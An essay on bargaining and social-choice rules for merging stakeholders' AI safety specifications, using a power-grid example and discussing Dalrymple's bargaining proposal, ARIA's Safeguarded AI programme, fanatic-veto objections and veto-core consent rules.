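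In their *Nautilus* essay *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI*, the researchers call their study a proof of concept with a relatively small number of online participants in the United Kingdom. They told PsyPost (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023) that earlier veil studies took place in India, Sweden and the USA, and that they would like to see theirs repeated across more cultures and with other uses of AI. Like the division experiments, their study concerned benefits, not risks.

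The trust and the regulator can't forget who they are when they choose a rule. Residents of the region come closer to real ignorance of their own position, because most of them don't know whether they will be in hospital during next year's power cut. A panel of residents could choose the rule, or at least the minimum, if both parties agreed beforehand to accept its decision.

### Bargaining over bargaining rules

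Without a veil, each party can propose the rule that suits it, so the parties need a procedure for resolving conflicting proposals. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) analyses one such procedure for two parties. Each party names a bargaining solution. If the two solutions give different outcomes, each party's payoff is capped at what its own solution gives it, and outcomes above either cap are removed from the feasible set. The parties then apply the same two solutions to the smaller set, repeating the process until the outcomes converge.

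Suppose the trust names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives the trust about 0.676, and the regulator names the Nash rule, which gives the regulator 0.80. The caps remove every outcome that gives the trust more than 0.676 or the regulator more than 0.80. B is still available, so by contraction independence the Nash rule still picks it and the regulator still claims 0.80. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends on each party's best case, which has fallen from 0.95 to 0.676 for the trust and from 0.90 to 0.80 for the regulator, so it now gives the trust only about 0.661. In the next round it gives the trust about 0.655, and the claims converge on B.

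The trust therefore gains nothing by naming the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If both parties had named it, the regulator would have received about 0.783, but could have received 0.80 by naming the Nash rule instead. Van Damme proves that, among the solutions the game allows, only the Nash solution is an equilibrium for every bargaining problem. This means that if one party names the Nash solution, the other cannot do better by naming a different one.

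This result depends heavily on which solutions the game allows. It allows only solutions that are Pareto-optimal, symmetric and invariant to rescaling, and that don't reward a party for being more risk-averse. Rescaling invariance rules out the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, which the trust and the regulator want. If the parties could name those rules, the trust would claim 0.95 and the regulator 0.84. Both rules satisfy contraction independence, so neither claim would ever shrink, and the procedure would go on forever without an agreement. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) describes a different game that allows every solution and any number of parties, and still supports the Nash solution.

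The procedure for resolving clashes matters just as much. Removing every outcome that gives a party more than it claimed favours rules that ignore unchosen options, so the game builds in much of what Nash's disputed axiom assumes. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed that the procedure can also end in an outcome that isn't Pareto-optimal, and fixed this flaw without changing the conclusion. But *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies a different procedure, Chun's, so that only the egalitarian solution is an equilibrium in every game.

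*A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) raises the baseline at each round instead of lowering the ceiling. Suppose each party's new baseline is the smaller of the amounts that the two proposed rules give it. If the trust names the utilitarian rule and the regulator names the egalitarian rule, the new baseline is (0.49, 0.60). The egalitarian rule then gives about (0.674, 0.784), but the utilitarian rule does not depend on the baseline and still gives (0.95, 0.60). After further rounds, the trust's baseline approaches 0.95, while the regulator's stays at 0.60. The same two proposals would deadlock van Damme's procedure, but here they lead to the outcome of the trust's rule.

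Giving the parties equal weights is a further assumption. In 1953 Nash analysed a game in which both parties state demands at the same time and get them only if the demands are jointly feasible. Any Pareto-optimal division can be an equilibrium of this game. To narrow down the equilibria, Nash made the boundary of the feasible set slightly uncertain, so that demands just beyond it had some chance of success. He argued that his bargaining solution is the only equilibrium this method selects as the uncertainty shrinks to zero.

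Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, show that this argument works equally well for every weighted Nash solution if the blur affects the two parties' payoffs differently. If overreaching harms the trust less than it harms the regulator, the trust can safely demand more. With a suitable blur, the parties would end up at about (0.717, 0.756), the outcome when the trust has twice the regulator's weight. Duman and Trockel conclude that equal weights need a separate justification, such as equity.

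I put little weight on these games as a reason to choose the Nash rule. They do show that a party committed to it can't be made worse off by someone proposing the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule under van Damme's procedure. But a regulator that disliked the result could ask why the parties should use that procedure.

### The regress, and rules that choose themselves

The regulator's question can be repeated indefinitely, because every procedure for choosing a rule is itself a rule that someone has to choose. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this problem in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) and stopped the regress by requiring unanimity.

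The regress is more serious for some purposes than for others. *Individual Choice of a Political-Economic Process* (1972) separates justifying a social decision, advising someone which rule to support, and predicting which rule a group will agree on. A prediction can start from existing institutions, but a justification is more vulnerable to the regress because any starting point can seem arbitrary to the party it disadvantages.

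One way to settle which rule to use would be to find one that selects itself when the parties use it to choose among rules. Suppose seven parties vote on policies P, Q and R. Three rank them P, Q, R, two rank them Q, R, P, and two rank them R, Q, P. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, selects P, while the Borda count selects Q. Now suppose the parties use plurality voting to choose between these two methods, knowing what each would select. Four of the seven prefer Q to P, so they vote for the Borda count, and plurality voting does not select itself.

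Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, calls a rule universally self-selective if it chooses itself whatever the parties' preferences and the rival rules. A dictatorship meets this condition because it always delivers the dictator's favourite outcome. Koray proved that only dictatorships meet it among rules that treat the options alike and respect unanimous preferences. A rule of this kind that always chooses itself must satisfy both the Pareto condition and Arrow's independence condition, and by Arrow's theorem only a dictatorship does.

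The theorem uses only rankings and allows any rival rule, including absurd ones. Koray and Slinko (2008), in *Self-selective social choice functions*, let a constitution exclude inefficient rivals and found that some non-trivial rules then choose themselves.

Rules that use cardinal utilities can pass a similar test much more easily. Suppose the grid's parties may choose any of the four rules or a lottery over them, with the baseline unchanged. The utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian rules each select themselves. The utilitarian rule does so because C still has the largest total. All three rules satisfy contraction independence, so limiting the options this way doesn't change their choices.

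The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule fails the test. The regulator's best case is now 0.84 instead of 0.90, because no rule on the list gives the regulator more. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule therefore selects the Nash rule with a probability of about 0.79 and the utilitarian rule otherwise, which gives about (0.712, 0.758). This failure counts against Kalai–Smorodinsky, but the test can't settle the dispute, because the trust's favourite and the regulator's favourite both pass.

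*Social Mechanism Design* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) argues that the fear of a regress is unfounded, because people's views about rules, and about rules for choosing rules, come from a few principles, so further levels soon add nothing new. It also points out that people can accept a decision for different reasons. If two of three friends want to eat at one restaurant and the third would rather go elsewhere but accepts majority rule, all three accept the majority's choice. On the grid, the trust might accept B because 0.65 is good enough for it, and the regulator might because it considers the Nash rule fair.

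Dietrich's *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial* proposes a related rule in which each person's preferred procedure counts as one vote for the option it would select, and the option with the most votes wins. Suppose two of five parties consider the utilitarian rule right, two prefer the Nash rule and one prefers the relative utilitarian rule. No rule has a majority, but B wins by three to two because the Nash and relative utilitarian rules both select it. With only the trust and the regulator, the method gives a tie. The method also assumes that the parties state their views about procedures honestly, which is doubtful once they can see what each procedure would give them.

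### Where to stop

Choosing the rule before anyone knows the policies makes honesty more likely. Suppose the verifier hasn't started, and each party thinks it equally likely that the table will look like the grid example or like its mirror image, with the parties' gains swapped. Each party can then calculate its own expected gain under each rule:

| Rule | Expected gain for each party |
|---|---|
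| Utilitarian | 0.35 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | about 0.304 |
| Nash | 0.30 |
| Egalitarian | 0.24 |

Both parties now prefer the utilitarian rule, and neither has had to compare its utility with the other's. The veil is real but thin, because the regulator prefers the Nash rule if it thinks the table has more than a 60% chance of favouring the trust. A trust that has already seen the power stations' engineering data would know a lot about those odds. Binmore's worry about enforcement also returns, because the party that the table disfavours gains nothing and may refuse to go ahead.

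Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, give a reason why it is futile to put off a vote on the voting rule until voters know which side they are on. Suppose a change needs a fixed number of votes, and the same number can alter that requirement. If enough voters want the change, they can pass it and will block any rule that would stop them. If too few want it, they also lack the votes to lower the requirement. In both cases, a vote on the rule can't alter the result.

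Requiring unanimity protects every party, but the parties need to know what happens if they fail to agree. If the default is to leave the AI off, both have a strong reason to settle, but a party that can bear delay may hold out for its favourite rule. If the default is a coin toss between their favourite rules, each party expects 0.72, and both can do better with a lottery between B and C. Using the Nash rule with this default as the baseline gives them about (0.745, 0.737), which none of the four rules gave at the original baseline. Because the choice of default also sets a baseline, the parties should examine it as carefully as the original one.

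The effort involved is another reason to stop. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems should approximate the agreements rational parties would reach, using low-effort methods such as fixed rules for routine cases and simulated bargaining for harder ones. In one formalisation, the ideal agreement maximises the Nash product, and the system chooses the method with the highest expected product after subtracting a penalty for the effort it takes. This formalisation assumes the Nash rule without arguing for it over its rivals.

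The subtraction also removes invariance to rescaling. On the grid, the product is 0.08 for B and 0.0525 for an even coin toss between A and C. If finding B costs 0.05 more than agreeing to the toss, the toss scores higher. Multiplying the regulator's utilities by five raises the difference in products from 0.0275 to 0.1375, so B scores higher. Designers who want to limit the cost of negotiation could set a fixed budget for it instead.

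A supermajority is useful only when there are more than two parties, since with two it means unanimity. It lets a large group act despite a few objectors, but it also lets the trust and the consumer group outvote the regulator two to one and adopt a rule that gives them C. The parties also need to decide how hard it should be to change the rule later. Barbera and Jackson mention a California law that required two thirds of voters to approve certain school bonds and taxes, although a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, Proposition 39 lowered it to 55% after passing with 53.4% of the vote.

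In their model, a voting rule is stable if it would survive a vote, held under that rule, to replace it. Each voter knows only how likely they are to favour future changes. If that likelihood is the same for everyone, majority rule is stable, whether the likelihood is high or low. But suppose four of ten voters favour 1% of changes and the other six favour 99%. The four want changes to require eight votes and the six want them to require four, and only requirements of seven or eight votes are stable. For some groups of voters, no requirement is stable. Making ordinary decisions by majority and requiring unanimity to amend that rule is always stable.

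Barbera and Jackson consider only rules that give every voter the same power. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, drops that restriction and proves that only a dictatorship is sure to survive. The proof assumes that voters are equally likely to favour or oppose each proposal, independently of each other, and may vote either way when indifferent. For example, if the trust, the regulator and the consumer group decide by majority rule, each gets its way three quarters of the time. The trust and the regulator would do equally well under a rule that passes a change only if both of them want it, so they may vote to switch, although the consumer group would then get its way only half the time. The two then have nothing to lose by switching again, to a rule under which either of them can pass a change alone. The trust can then use that power to make itself dictator.

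If indifferent voters always kept the existing rule, this slide would never start. Requiring unanimity to change the grid's merging rule would be safer still, but it would let one party block a needed repair. Gafni is sceptical of such two-level arrangements, because whoever controls ordinary decisions about budgets, appointments and emergencies can leave the higher rule without effect. On the grid, a majority that couldn't change the Nash rule could still cut the budget for proving the policies that the regulator wants.

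## Why safe-AI designers proposed Nash bargaining, and the objections

In December 2022, more than a year before writing the thesis for ARIA's programme, David Dalrymple published an outline called the Open Agency Architecture. It described an AI system that would use a formal model of the world to help humanity through the period in which badly designed AI could cause a catastrophe. The plan would affect everyone, so it included a "bargaining solver" to choose between policies when people disagreed.

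Kolly and Segerie explain where the solver fits in in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023). (Davidad is Dalrymple's nickname, and Dalrymple proofread the explanation.) Language models first help people state their wishes in the formal language of the world model, and look for extreme cases in which the stated wishes come true but people are unhappy anyway. Designers then train several policies inside the world model and calculate each stakeholder's expected utility under each one. The solver uses these utilities to pick a policy.

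Training can partly decide the outcome before the solver runs, because the training reward also combines the stakeholders' wishes. If the reward added the grid's two requirements with equal weight, training would find only policy C, and finding A or B would take different weights. The designers therefore have to train with many sets of weights to give the solver policies to choose between. Dalrymple's description allows for this, since it has the solver work on the whole Pareto frontier.

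Dalrymple proposed Nash bargaining in *A list of core AI safety problems*, published in August 2023. The last of the list's 13 problems is how to make a plan for the whole world fair. Dalrymple's answer is to accept different models and specifications from all stakeholders, then look for a Nash bargaining solution "with respect to the random dictator policy", a lottery that picks one stakeholder to decide alone.

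### The reasons Dalrymple gave

Dalrymple first justifies bargaining by asserting an ethical obligation to propose plans that come as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The second, practical reason is that engineers and governments need to feel good about the work and cooperate without hiding their goals.

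An annex to Kolly and Segerie's explanation, written largely by Dalrymple, gives more detail on the practical reason. Companies and governments racing to build AI would be more willing to join a coalition if they expected the result to be better for all of them than the race. Dalrymple adds that this works only if they believe that even the winner would face a real risk of catastrophe. A bargain would also let supporters defend regulation on grounds of fairness and public benefit as well as safety. Critch had similarly argued in 2017 that would-be owners of a shared machine are more likely to build separate, competing machines if bargaining over the shared one is difficult.

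These are reasons to bargain, but they don't favour the Nash rule over its rivals. On the grid, the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules also leave both parties better off than today, so they could hold a coalition together too. The only reason in the list for choosing the Nash rule specifically is that it "balances fairness and Pareto-optimality", and supporters of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule could say the same of theirs.

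Bargaining theory provides better reasons that are missing from the list. The Nash rule needs no common unit of utility, and governments with different religions and economies are unlikely to agree on one. The rule is also consistent, so a subgroup can't use it to reopen a finished agreement.

Dalrymple's aims include improvements both by people's own lights and "from a depersonalized well-being perspective". The Nash rule serves the first aim because each party supplies its own utilities. It fits the second poorly, because that aim seems to require comparing one person's well-being with another's, and the rule's main attraction is that it avoids this comparison.

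### A lottery over dictators as the baseline

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt considered a similar lottery as a baseline for moral theories. Dalrymple later explained, in reply to an objection, that the chosen dictator may only pick from Pareto improvements on a world with "no superintelligence". The proposal therefore has two baselines: the world without superintelligence, which limits what a dictator can choose, and the lottery over the dictators' choices, from which the Nash rule measures gains.

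On the grid, the first baseline is present operation, (0.25, 0.60). If the lottery picks the trust, it chooses C. If it picks the regulator, the regulator chooses A. With equal chances, the second baseline is

½ × (0.95, 0.60) + ½ × (0.25, 0.90) = (0.60, 0.75).

Policy B improves on this by 0.05 for each party. Mixing in C with probability q makes the product of gains (0.05 + 0.30q) × (0.05 − 0.20q), which is largest when q is 1/24. The outcome is about (0.66, 0.79), close to the (0.65, 0.80) that the Nash rule gives when it starts from present operation.

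This helps explain Dalrymple's remark about balance. The lottery is fair in that each party has the same chance of deciding, but it isn't Pareto-optimal. The Nash rule improves on it by about 0.06 for the trust and 0.04 for the regulator.

The drawback is that the outcome now depends heavily on each party's favourite policy, even if nobody ends up using it. Suppose A fails its late check. The regulator's favourite becomes B, so the lottery gives (0.80, 0.70). That point is already Pareto-optimal, so the Nash rule can't improve on it for both parties. The regulator's chance falls from 0.79 to 0.70, even though A had no part in the original outcome. The ordinary Nash rule keeps B, and even the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome moves less, to (0.74, 0.74).

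A party can also use its choice as dictator as a threat. Suppose that policy F, which gives (0.95, 0.76), passes verification alongside the other three. C and F both give the trust 0.95, so it is indifferent between them. If it would choose F as dictator, the final outcome is (0.60, 0.83). If it would choose C, the regulator's baseline is lower and the outcome is (0.80, 0.79). The trust therefore gains 0.20 by promising to pick C, which is worse for the river. The designers could prevent this by requiring an indifferent dictator to choose the policy that is best for the others, but near-ties would cause the same problem.

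Accepting different world models also means that a party can gain from pessimism about its rival's favourite policy. Suppose the regulator's own model gives it a 0.55 chance under C, below its present 0.60. The regulator then no longer sees C as a Pareto improvement. The best option the trust could choose as dictator would be a lottery with an 80% chance of C and a 20% chance of B, which gives the trust 0.89. The final outcome moves to B, which is slightly better for the regulator on the original figures. The designers would therefore need to audit the parties' models as well as their wishes.

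### What a fanatic could demand

As first published, the list did not limit what the dictator could do. In a comment on *A list of core AI safety problems*, Thomas Cederborg objected that a tiny number of fanatics could then dominate the outcome. Some people believe that heretics deserve eternal torture, and a powerful AI would be very good at finding ways to hurt people. Everyone else would accept terrible terms to avoid the chance that a fanatic became dictator.

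A hypothetical case with 1,000 people shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a well-run AI would be worth 1 unit to each person, compared with no AI, but one of the 1,000 is a fanatic who would use it to make everybody else 1,000,000 units worse off. Under the lottery, each of the other 999 people has an expected utility of

0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1,000,000 ≈ −999.

Relative to this baseline, a deal that leaves each of them 900 units worse off than today counts as a gain of 99. The more harm the AI could do, the more the fanatic can demand, even though the fanatic's chance of becoming dictator stays at one in a thousand.

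Cederborg had raised the same objection to a version of "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal for an AI that would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. In that version, imaginary delegates bargain on everyone's behalf from a random-dictator baseline. Cederborg argued that the result would be far worse than extinction.

Dalrymple's clarification answers this objection. No dictator could choose to torture heretics, because that would make them worse off than they would be without superintelligence. This limit also matters when nobody is malicious. Suppose the regulator again submits the policy (0, 1.00), which is certain to interrupt the hospital's supply. If dictators could choose anything, the baseline would be (0.475, 0.80) and the outcome about (0.56, 0.83). With the limit, the regulator could only choose a lottery that left the trust at 0.25, and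 the outcome would be about (0.65, 0.80). The trust would then lose less than 0.01 from the harmful policy, instead of 0.10.

The protection depends on the world it refers to. Cederborg points out that if life without superintelligence would be bad for everyone, the limit permits outcomes that are nearly as bad. The limit is also easier to apply at the start than later. The grid's designers can measure how the grid runs today. After ten years under an AI system, they could only estimate how it would have run without one, and the parties would have reason to argue about the estimate.

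### Two people who can block everything

Cederborg replied that the revised proposal has a different problem, because there may be no Pareto improvements at all. Suppose that Gregg and Jeff are both committed to punishing heretics but disagree about who the heretics are, and that everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. Then anything that improves anyone's life makes the world worse according to Gregg or Jeff. If no offer could persuade them to tolerate an AI that neglects what they see as its duty to punish heretics, no policy is acceptable to everyone, even if Gregg and Jeff are the only two such people among billions.

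The choice of parties matters for the same reason. In another of Cederborg's examples, only Bob and Dave bargain. Bob regards half of humanity as heretics and wants them punished, while Dave is an altruist who cares about the average quality of life. They could agree on a policy that makes life terrible for the people Bob considers heretics and much better for everyone else. The bargaining rule doesn't protect those people because none of them is a party to the bargain.

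A reader who debated the problem with Cederborg in another discussion replied that most fanatics would let heretics benefit in exchange for a large enough benefit to themselves. For example, suppose nine heretics and one fanatic can share 20 new cakes. The fanatic gains 1 for each cake they receive and loses 1 for each cake a heretic receives. If the fanatic takes 11 cakes and each heretic gets one, the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic gains 1, so all ten are better off.

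Starting from no new cakes, the Nash rule picks this division. If the fanatic cared only about their own cakes, the rule would give everyone two. Resenting other people's cakes raises the fanatic's share from 2 to 11 and halves everyone else's. A deal exists, but it rewards spite, so a party without spite would have a reason to pretend to be spiteful.

Cederborg answered that some people consider an AI unethical if it lets heretics escape punishment, and would prefer a world without it whatever else it offered. Expected-utility theory doesn't rule this out, because such a person can rank every policy consistently and still place them all below the baseline.

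The reader made three further suggestions:

- People might abandon such views if they knew more and reflected for longer. This may be true of some, but the proposal for safe AI uses the specifications that people submit, so it can't rely on what they would want after reflection.
- The baseline could be a world in which the AI exists but does nothing. Nobody could then reject a policy merely because the AI exists. Cederborg replied that someone might tolerate an AI that never acts and still reject one that acts without punishing heretics.
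- The rule could ignore any wish for other people to be worse off. Cederborg replied that this would not cover every blocking demand, because two people can also hold incompatible views about what makes an AI ethical.

The third suggestion is the most useful for safety specifications. Designers could test a party by asking whether it would accept a policy that met its own requirement equally well and also helped someone else. The river regulator would accept it, because it has nothing against a secure hospital supply, but the cake fanatic would not. The test doesn't identify someone who objects on principle to any AI running the grid, so somebody would still have to decide whose objections count.

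Cederborg suggests giving each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to that person. This would protect heretics from fanatics without anyone having to judge the fanatics' morality. Cederborg acknowledges that the idea is underspecified and that many borderline cases would be arbitrary. The grid example is a borderline case because a wish for a cool river doesn't mention the hospital but limits how much electricity the hospital can have.

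The empty-set objection is an objection to requiring unanimity, so it applies equally to the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules, which also require that nobody falls below the baseline. The utilitarian rule avoids it by giving nobody a veto, but would count a fanatic's pleasure in other people's suffering as a benefit. The objection seems decisive against a plan that needs the consent of every person alive, and Dalrymple's phrase "as close as possible" may be a sensible concession to it. It is unlikely to arise between two public bodies with limited legal duties.

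When there is no agreement, the AI stays off. On the grid this is disappointing but safe, since the hospital keeps its present supply. Failing to agree is more dangerous in Dalrymple's larger plan. The same list includes the risk that someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first, and a proposal to limit computing power to prevent this. Without such limits, the world after a failed negotiation could be much worse than the baseline the parties used.

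### Who counts, and who measures

Kolly and Segerie raise a more ordinary set of objections. They describe the plan as a political bargain in place of a solution to the problem of giving AI the right goals, and ask:

- who the stakeholders would be, with countries, religions, companies and future generations among the candidates
- how they would be represented
- how much weight each would have
- how anyone would measure their gains and losses.

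They hope that most stakeholders would put humanity's survival first and that testing would expose harmful wishes, but they consider the overall robustness uncertain.

Using a random dictator as the baseline makes the choice of weights more important, because the number of parties can count twice. Suppose nine identical trusts bargain with one regulator. The dictator has a nine in ten chance of being a trust, so the baseline is (0.88, 0.63). The trusts also account for nine of the ten gains multiplied in the Nash product. The outcome is about (0.90, 0.63), which gives the regulator a gain of only about 0.03 over present operation, compared with about 0.05 if present operation were the baseline. Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid this double counting between moral theories by letting the theories' shares affect only the baseline.

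Dalrymple recognised that the plan needed a substantive answer to the question of who gets high bargaining power, and mentioned citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as possibilities. That is a reasonable start for people alive now. Future generations are harder to include, because somebody else must report their utilities. Some of them will be born only under certain policies, so their baseline is unclear.

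The measurement problem is smaller on the grid, where a verifier calculates each party's chances. But the verifier measures only what the specifications cover. A patient on a home ventilator loses just as much in a power cut as a patient in the hospital, but neither party's column includes the home patient's loss.

### What ARIA asked for, and what followed

Dalrymple took the bargaining question to ARIA, but not the Nash rule. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis mentions bargaining solutions only briefly, and its only Nash idea is "Nash equilibrium", which is a stable set of choices, not a bargaining rule.

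The thesis uses that concept to continue the coalition argument from 2023. In a simple model, two players each decide whether to race ahead with ordinary AI or commit to the slower, verified kind. Cooperation can become a stable choice if the verified route takes less than about 15 years and delivers more than about 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI during that time. The model also assumes that, if the winning AI has a safe design, the player who loses the race keeps at least 99% of the winner's utility. The thesis justifies this by describing such a design as multilateral. The rule for merging specifications would have to make that assumption true, so the choice of rule matters more to the argument than the thesis's brief mention of it suggests.

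ARIA's October 2024 call for proposals doesn't name the Nash rule either. ARIA planned to fund two to six teams for up to 18 months. The teams could produce mathematical theories, algorithms or decision procedures that organisations could adopt in their bylaws.

ARIA chose six teams. Judging by the project titles, only Markus Brill's team at the University of Warwick works directly on merging, in a project called "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems". The others cover law-following AI, formal models of society, the governance of research organisations, private verification and public deliberation about specifications. The next section discusses *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, the ARIA-funded paper on collective consent.

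In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple explained why ARIA had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. Frontier models had improved faster than expected, so Dalrymple thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA had set aside £18 million for the machine-learning work. In a 2026 thesis, Ammann moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

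ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications to physical systems, such as electricity grids, in favour of cybersecurity. According to ARIA's programme page, this was because rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. The page now lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding, whose targets include the code on millions of Android devices.

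The work on merging preferences continued after these changes. Ammann's goal is for specifications to be "defensibly close" to what the affected public would endorse on reflection, but he names no preferred rule for merging them. The programme ends in late 2027, and its funding for tools, which includes this work, is fully allocated. In its 2024 call, ARIA promised another £1 million to evaluate the effects of these systems on society, with applications opening around late 2026. Its programme page doesn't mention that second call.

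The move to cybersecurity probably matters more to this strand than the changes in funding. Dalrymple's example of a first project was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. The hospital trust and the river regulator would both want that firewall to work, so they would have little to bargain over. The cancelled round for physical systems would have been more likely to test a merging rule on parties who want different things.

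## Rules that approve a set of options instead of picking one

The ARIA-funded team working on merging preferences has begun by asking which policies are acceptable, whereas Dalrymple asks which one to pick. A safety specification may only need to state the acceptable policies, so that someone else can choose among them later. Dalrymple's gatekeeper would work like this, since it only sets limits on an AI agent.

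In January 2024, Heitzig, a member of the team, told a mailing list that ARIA's programme thesis mentioned social choice theory and that Dalrymple wanted to work with researchers in the field (*ARIA's Programme on Safeguarded AI*, 2024).

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (September 2026), Chris Dong and colleagues ask which options a society should consent to. Each party gives every option a utility and approves those that reach a minimum it sets. The rule then permits any number of options, from none to all. One of the paper's examples is an autonomous energy grid, whose operators must decide which actions the system may take without human approval.

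### Three reasons to exclude an option

Dong and colleagues give three reasons for withholding consent from an option:

- Too few parties approve of it.
- It harms a minority disproportionately.
- A clearly better option is available.

They also want to be able to trace every exclusion to the parties or options responsible, so that a designer whose policy is excluded can find out who objected.

A fixed threshold, such as approval by half the parties, deals with the first reason. Dong and colleagues prove that any rule that judges each option independently of the others and meets some basic conditions of equal treatment must be a threshold rule. But a threshold only counts objections, so it treats thirty mild objections scattered among a hundred parties the same as thirty from people who live along one stretch of river and all rank the policy last.

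To protect groups like that, the paper adapts the proportional veto core, an idea the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981. Roughly, a group that makes up 30% of the parties should be able to veto 30% of the options. In the adapted version, the disapproval veto core, a group can block an option if every member disapproves of it and the share of options that all members prefer to it is greater than one minus the group's share of the parties.

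Suppose ten parties consider ten policies, and three of the parties are river authorities that rank the policies identically. They make up 30% of the parties, so they can block a policy if they prefer more than 70% of the policies to it. They prefer nine policies to their last choice and eight to their second-last, so they can block both. They can't block their third-last choice, because they prefer only seven policies to it, which is exactly 70%.

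The disapproval veto core can permit an option that nobody approves of. Suppose three parties consider policies P, Q, R and S. Each of P, Q and R is the last choice of a different party, and the other two parties approve of it. All three parties disapprove of S and rank it second-last. To block a policy alone, a party must prefer more than two thirds of the policies to it. Each party prefers three quarters of the policies to its last choice, so it can block that choice. No party or group of parties can block S, so the rule permits only S.

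One remedy is to give every group twice as much veto power. An option then needs approval from at least half the parties, but 10% of the parties can veto 20% of the options. Doubling can also change an option from blocked to permitted when another objector joins, because the group that was blocking it now makes up a smaller share of the parties. Dong and colleagues found options vulnerable to this in 56 of 60 cases about kidney patients.

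They prefer the approval-weighted veto core, which divides the size of the blocking group by the number of parties that approve of the option. If the other seven parties all approve of a policy, the three river authorities count as 3/7, or about 43%, and can block it if it is among their bottom four. If only five parties approve, the authorities count as 60% and can block it if it is among their bottom five. This rule also requires approval from at least half the parties, but it gives small groups little extra power. A group of 10% can always veto about 11% of the options, and a group of 30% about 43%. In the example with P, Q, R and S, the rule permits nothing.

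The third reason for exclusion requires comparing options. For each option in a pair, Dong and colleagues count the parties that approve of only that option, plus those that disapprove of both but prefer it. They keep the options that can reach every other option through a chain of pairwise wins or ties. If any options have every party's approval, this test permits exactly those. Applying it after the approval-weighted veto core gives a rule that respects all three reasons.

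### Tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets. In one, people ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could mark any of them as unacceptable. The other four covered simulated voters, surveys from political elections, 301 people's priorities for kidney patients, and 137 countries' preferences about self-driving cars. The table shows the number of cases in which a rule permitted at least one option that it arguably should have excluded.

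| Data | Cases | Disapproval veto core: permitted an option with less than half the parties' approval | Half-approval threshold: permitted an option that a group could veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers | 319 | 52 | 50 |
| Simulated voters | 600 | 347 | 115 |
| Political elections | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Kidney patients | 60 | 60 | 37 |
| Self-driving cars | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The approval-weighted veto core made neither mistake in any case, as the theorems guarantee. But when a unanimously approved option was available, it permitted other options in 132 of the 175 cases about AI answers and in all 60 about cars. Adding the comparison test removed every failure of this kind but left far fewer options. With 50 simulated options, the approval-weighted veto core permitted about 30% on average, while the combined rule permitted about 3.5%, or fewer than two options.

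These results show that the problems are common, at least in data like these, but they are weaker evidence about what people would accept as a safety specification. The researchers inferred many of the approvals, for example by assuming that a country approves of its top 20%, 30% or 40% of policies. Many voters in the election surveys ranked only their favourites, which reveals little about what they most wanted to avoid. None of the participants saw the rules' results or said whether they found them fair.

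### Measuring support by volume

A veto core depends on how many of the listed options a party prefers to a given one, so adding copies of an option can change the result. Suppose the trust and the regulator both demand a chance of at least 0.70. With only A, B and C on the list, the disapproval veto core permits B alone. The trust disapproves of B but can't block it, because one party out of two must prefer more than half of the listed policies to the one it blocks, and the trust prefers only C to B. If the trust submits two more copies of C, it prefers three of the five policies to B and can block it. The regulator prefers only A and B to C and its copies, so it can no longer block them. The rule now permits only C and its copies.

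In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) consider every policy a controller could follow instead of relying on submitted lists. Each party has a reward function that scores each action the system might take in each state. Observing how a party would act can reveal everything about this function except its zero point and unit, so the researchers want rules that don't depend on either.

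A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. With these frequencies as coordinates, the set of all possible policies forms a solid with many dimensions. A policy's score for a party is the share of the solid's volume made up of policies the party likes less, which is the chance that the party would prefer this policy to one drawn at random from the solid. Voting rules that need ranks can use these shares instead.

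The lotteries over A, B and C give a simplified version, because they form a triangle with a policy at each corner. The trust prefers B to about 57% of the triangle, and the regulator prefers it to about 67%. Three rules then give the following results:

- The Borda count adds the two shares and picks B, with a total of about 1.24.
- The max-quantile rule makes the smallest share as large as possible. It picks about (0.663, 0.791), which each party prefers to about 61% of the triangle.
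- The original veto core lets each party veto the half it likes least, and excludes anything that both could improve on. It leaves the outcomes from about (0.624, 0.806) to about (0.690, 0.773).

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes are inside this last range, and the utilitarian and egalitarian outcomes are outside it.

Alamdari and colleagues show that a volume-based veto core with a small tolerance is never empty and that an algorithm can find a policy in it efficiently. The algorithm lets each party in turn remove a roughly equal share of the volume, starting with the policies that party likes least.

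They also prove that there is a policy that every party prefers to at least 1/e (about 37%) of all policies, however many parties there are. The proof uses the solid's centre of mass. By a theorem of Branko Grünbaum, any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. No higher fraction can be guaranteed in general, but a particular problem may allow a much better policy, which the max-quantile rule searches for.

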